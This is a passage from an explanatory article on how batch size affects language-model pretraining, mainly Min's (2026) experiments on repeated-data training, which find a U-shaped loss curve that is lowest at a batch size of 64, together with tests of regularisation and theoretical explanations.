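|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 128 | 1.937 | 17.0% |
| 1 billion | 256 | 1.826 | 21.9% |
| 3 billion | 128 | 1.627 | 34.8% |
| 3 billion | 256 | 1.606 | 37.1% |

The smaller batch, b = 128, did worse on both measures. But Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings that suited b = 256, so retuning might have narrowed the difference. They also found that, at the same pre-training loss, the smaller batch tended to do better on the benchmarks, especially early in training. The benchmarks test tasks that differ from the training text, so small batches could help there in a way that the pre-training loss doesn't measure.

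### A billion tokens, many times over

High-quality text is limited, so developers may have to train on the same text repeatedly. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied training when computation is plentiful but text is scarce. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, or about 244,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned AdamW's learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs. The table gives the lowest loss on held-out text, with the number of epochs in brackets.

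| Batch size | 153 million parameters | 474 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not tested | not tested | 3.017 (20) |
| 32 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
| 256 | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
| 512 | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

For all three models, the loss is lowest at a batch size of 64 sequences and rises on either side. For the largest model, the loss is 0.147 lower at b = 64 than at b = 512, which means that the correct next token gets about 16% more probability, as a geometric mean. When Min repeated the runs for b = 32 to 256 on other samples of a billion tokens, the results had a standard deviation of at most about 0.003, and b = 64 was always best. Two formulas derived from single-pass training give batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7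 times as large for the same amount of computation.

Min also compared training loss with held-out loss for the largest model. After one epoch, held-out loss was 4.000 for b = 512 and 3.397 for b = 64, because the larger batch size had allowed too few updates (only 477). Later, training loss for b = 512 fell below that for b = 64, but held-out loss remained higher and began to rise after eight epochs. The generalisation gap was therefore larger at b = 512, and poor optimisation can't explain the higher held-out loss in these later epochs. Smith and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in image classifiers trained with very large batches.

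With b = 16, training loss was about the same as with b = 64 in the early epochs and lower in the later ones, but held-out loss was higher throughout. Min concludes that the extra updates eventually led to overfitting.

Batch size also affects how long repeated text remains useful. Earlier work had found that training for about four passes over the same text is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. In Min's experiments, larger batches kept repeated text nearly as good as new text for more epochs but for fewer updates.

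### Other regularisation and imitations of noise

If small batches help by limiting overfitting, they should matter less when something else limits it. Min tested several changes to the training recipe. One was to cut the documents into new sequences in every epoch. Another was to use a single table of token vectors, or embeddings, for both input and output, and to apply weight decay to it. For the largest model, with the other settings retuned, the held-out losses were:

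| Recipe | b = 64 | b = 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequences and batches in every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences in new batches (original recipe) | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| New sequences in every epoch | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| New sequences, shared embeddings with weight decay | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

The full set of changes cut the disadvantage of b = 512 by more than 40% relative to the original recipe. It also moved the best batch size from 64 to 128 for the two smaller models, but left it at 64 for the largest. This resembles the effect of label smoothing and data augmentation on image classifiers. Larger batches also did relatively better on larger collections of unique text, which are harder to overfit.

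Small batches take a long time, because each update has to wait for the one before it. With the largest model and time for only about 8,000 updates, a larger batch on 64 processors gave the lowest loss. With time for 32,000, a smaller batch on 16 processors did better. Min therefore looked for ways to get the benefit of small-batch noise while still processing large batches in parallel:

- Reducing the batch size during training, or training several copies of a model and merging them, didn't give a lower loss for the same training time.
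- Adding structured noise to large-batch gradients caused repeated spikes in the gradients, and training never became stable.
- DiLoCo, a method in which several machines each take many small-batch steps before combining their results, had mixed effects. With a total batch of 1,024 and 1,907 updates, it lowered the held-out loss slightly, from 3.226 to 3.217. After 5,722 updates, the loss was 3.128 with DiLoCo and 3.122 without it. However, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, was 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points higher than in the best run with the same number of updates.

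### Extra steps or missing noise?

The stability bounds explain only one side of the U-shaped curve. For smooth convex losses, the bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to the sum of the step sizes. This bound doesn't apply to these models or to AdamW, but the trend it predicts can be compared with Min's results. The sums below ignore the warm-up and the final decay of the learning rate.

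| Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Learning rate | Sum of step sizes | η/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 305,000 | 0.0005 | 153 | 0.000031 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 0.001 | 76 | 0.000016 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 0.002 | 7.6 | 0.000004 |

The sum is twice as large for b = 16 as for b = 64, which fits the larger gap at b = 16. But it is ten times smaller for b = 512, where the gap is also larger than at b = 64. The burn-in bound for nonconvex losses doesn't explain the larger gap at b = 512 either, because it doesn't rise with the batch size when the number of epochs is fixed.

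Theories based on gradient noise have the opposite problem. The bound of He and colleagues falls as η/b rises, as long as the noise isn't too strong, which fits the larger gap at b = 512 but not the one at b = 16. For Adam, η/√b may be a better measure of gradient noise. It is the same for b = 16 and b = 64 and about 30% lower for b = 512, so gradient noise could explain the larger gap at b = 512, and the number of updates could explain the one at b = 16. The theorems of Tang and colleagues also predict that Adam fits more of the noise in the data with large batches, though only for artificial data.

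Part of the left side of the U may come from a poorly chosen β₂ rather than from overfitting. Min kept β₂ at 0.95 for every batch size, whereas the rule of Marek and colleagues would raise it to about 0.987 when going from b = 64 to b = 16. After the first epoch, before any text had been repeated, the held-out loss was already 0.023 higher at b = 16 than at b = 64. Overfitting to repeated text can't have caused that gap, but the choice of β₂ might have. The gap grew to 0.039 after four epochs and was 0.040 after 20. The lower training loss at b = 16 in later epochs is still evidence of overfitting, but retuning β₂ could make the left side of the U shallower or move the minimum to a smaller batch.

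On the right side, Min infers the role of noise from the pattern of losses and calls it only likely. The runs with b = 64 and b = 512 also differ in number of updates, learning rate and total weight decay, which was about ten times smaller in the best run with b = 512. Tuning could have chosen stronger weight decay for that run, so the difference in weight decay is probably not the whole explanation. A more direct test would add realistic small-batch noise to large-batch training and keep everything else the same, but when Min tried to add structured noise, training was unstable and the attempt failed.
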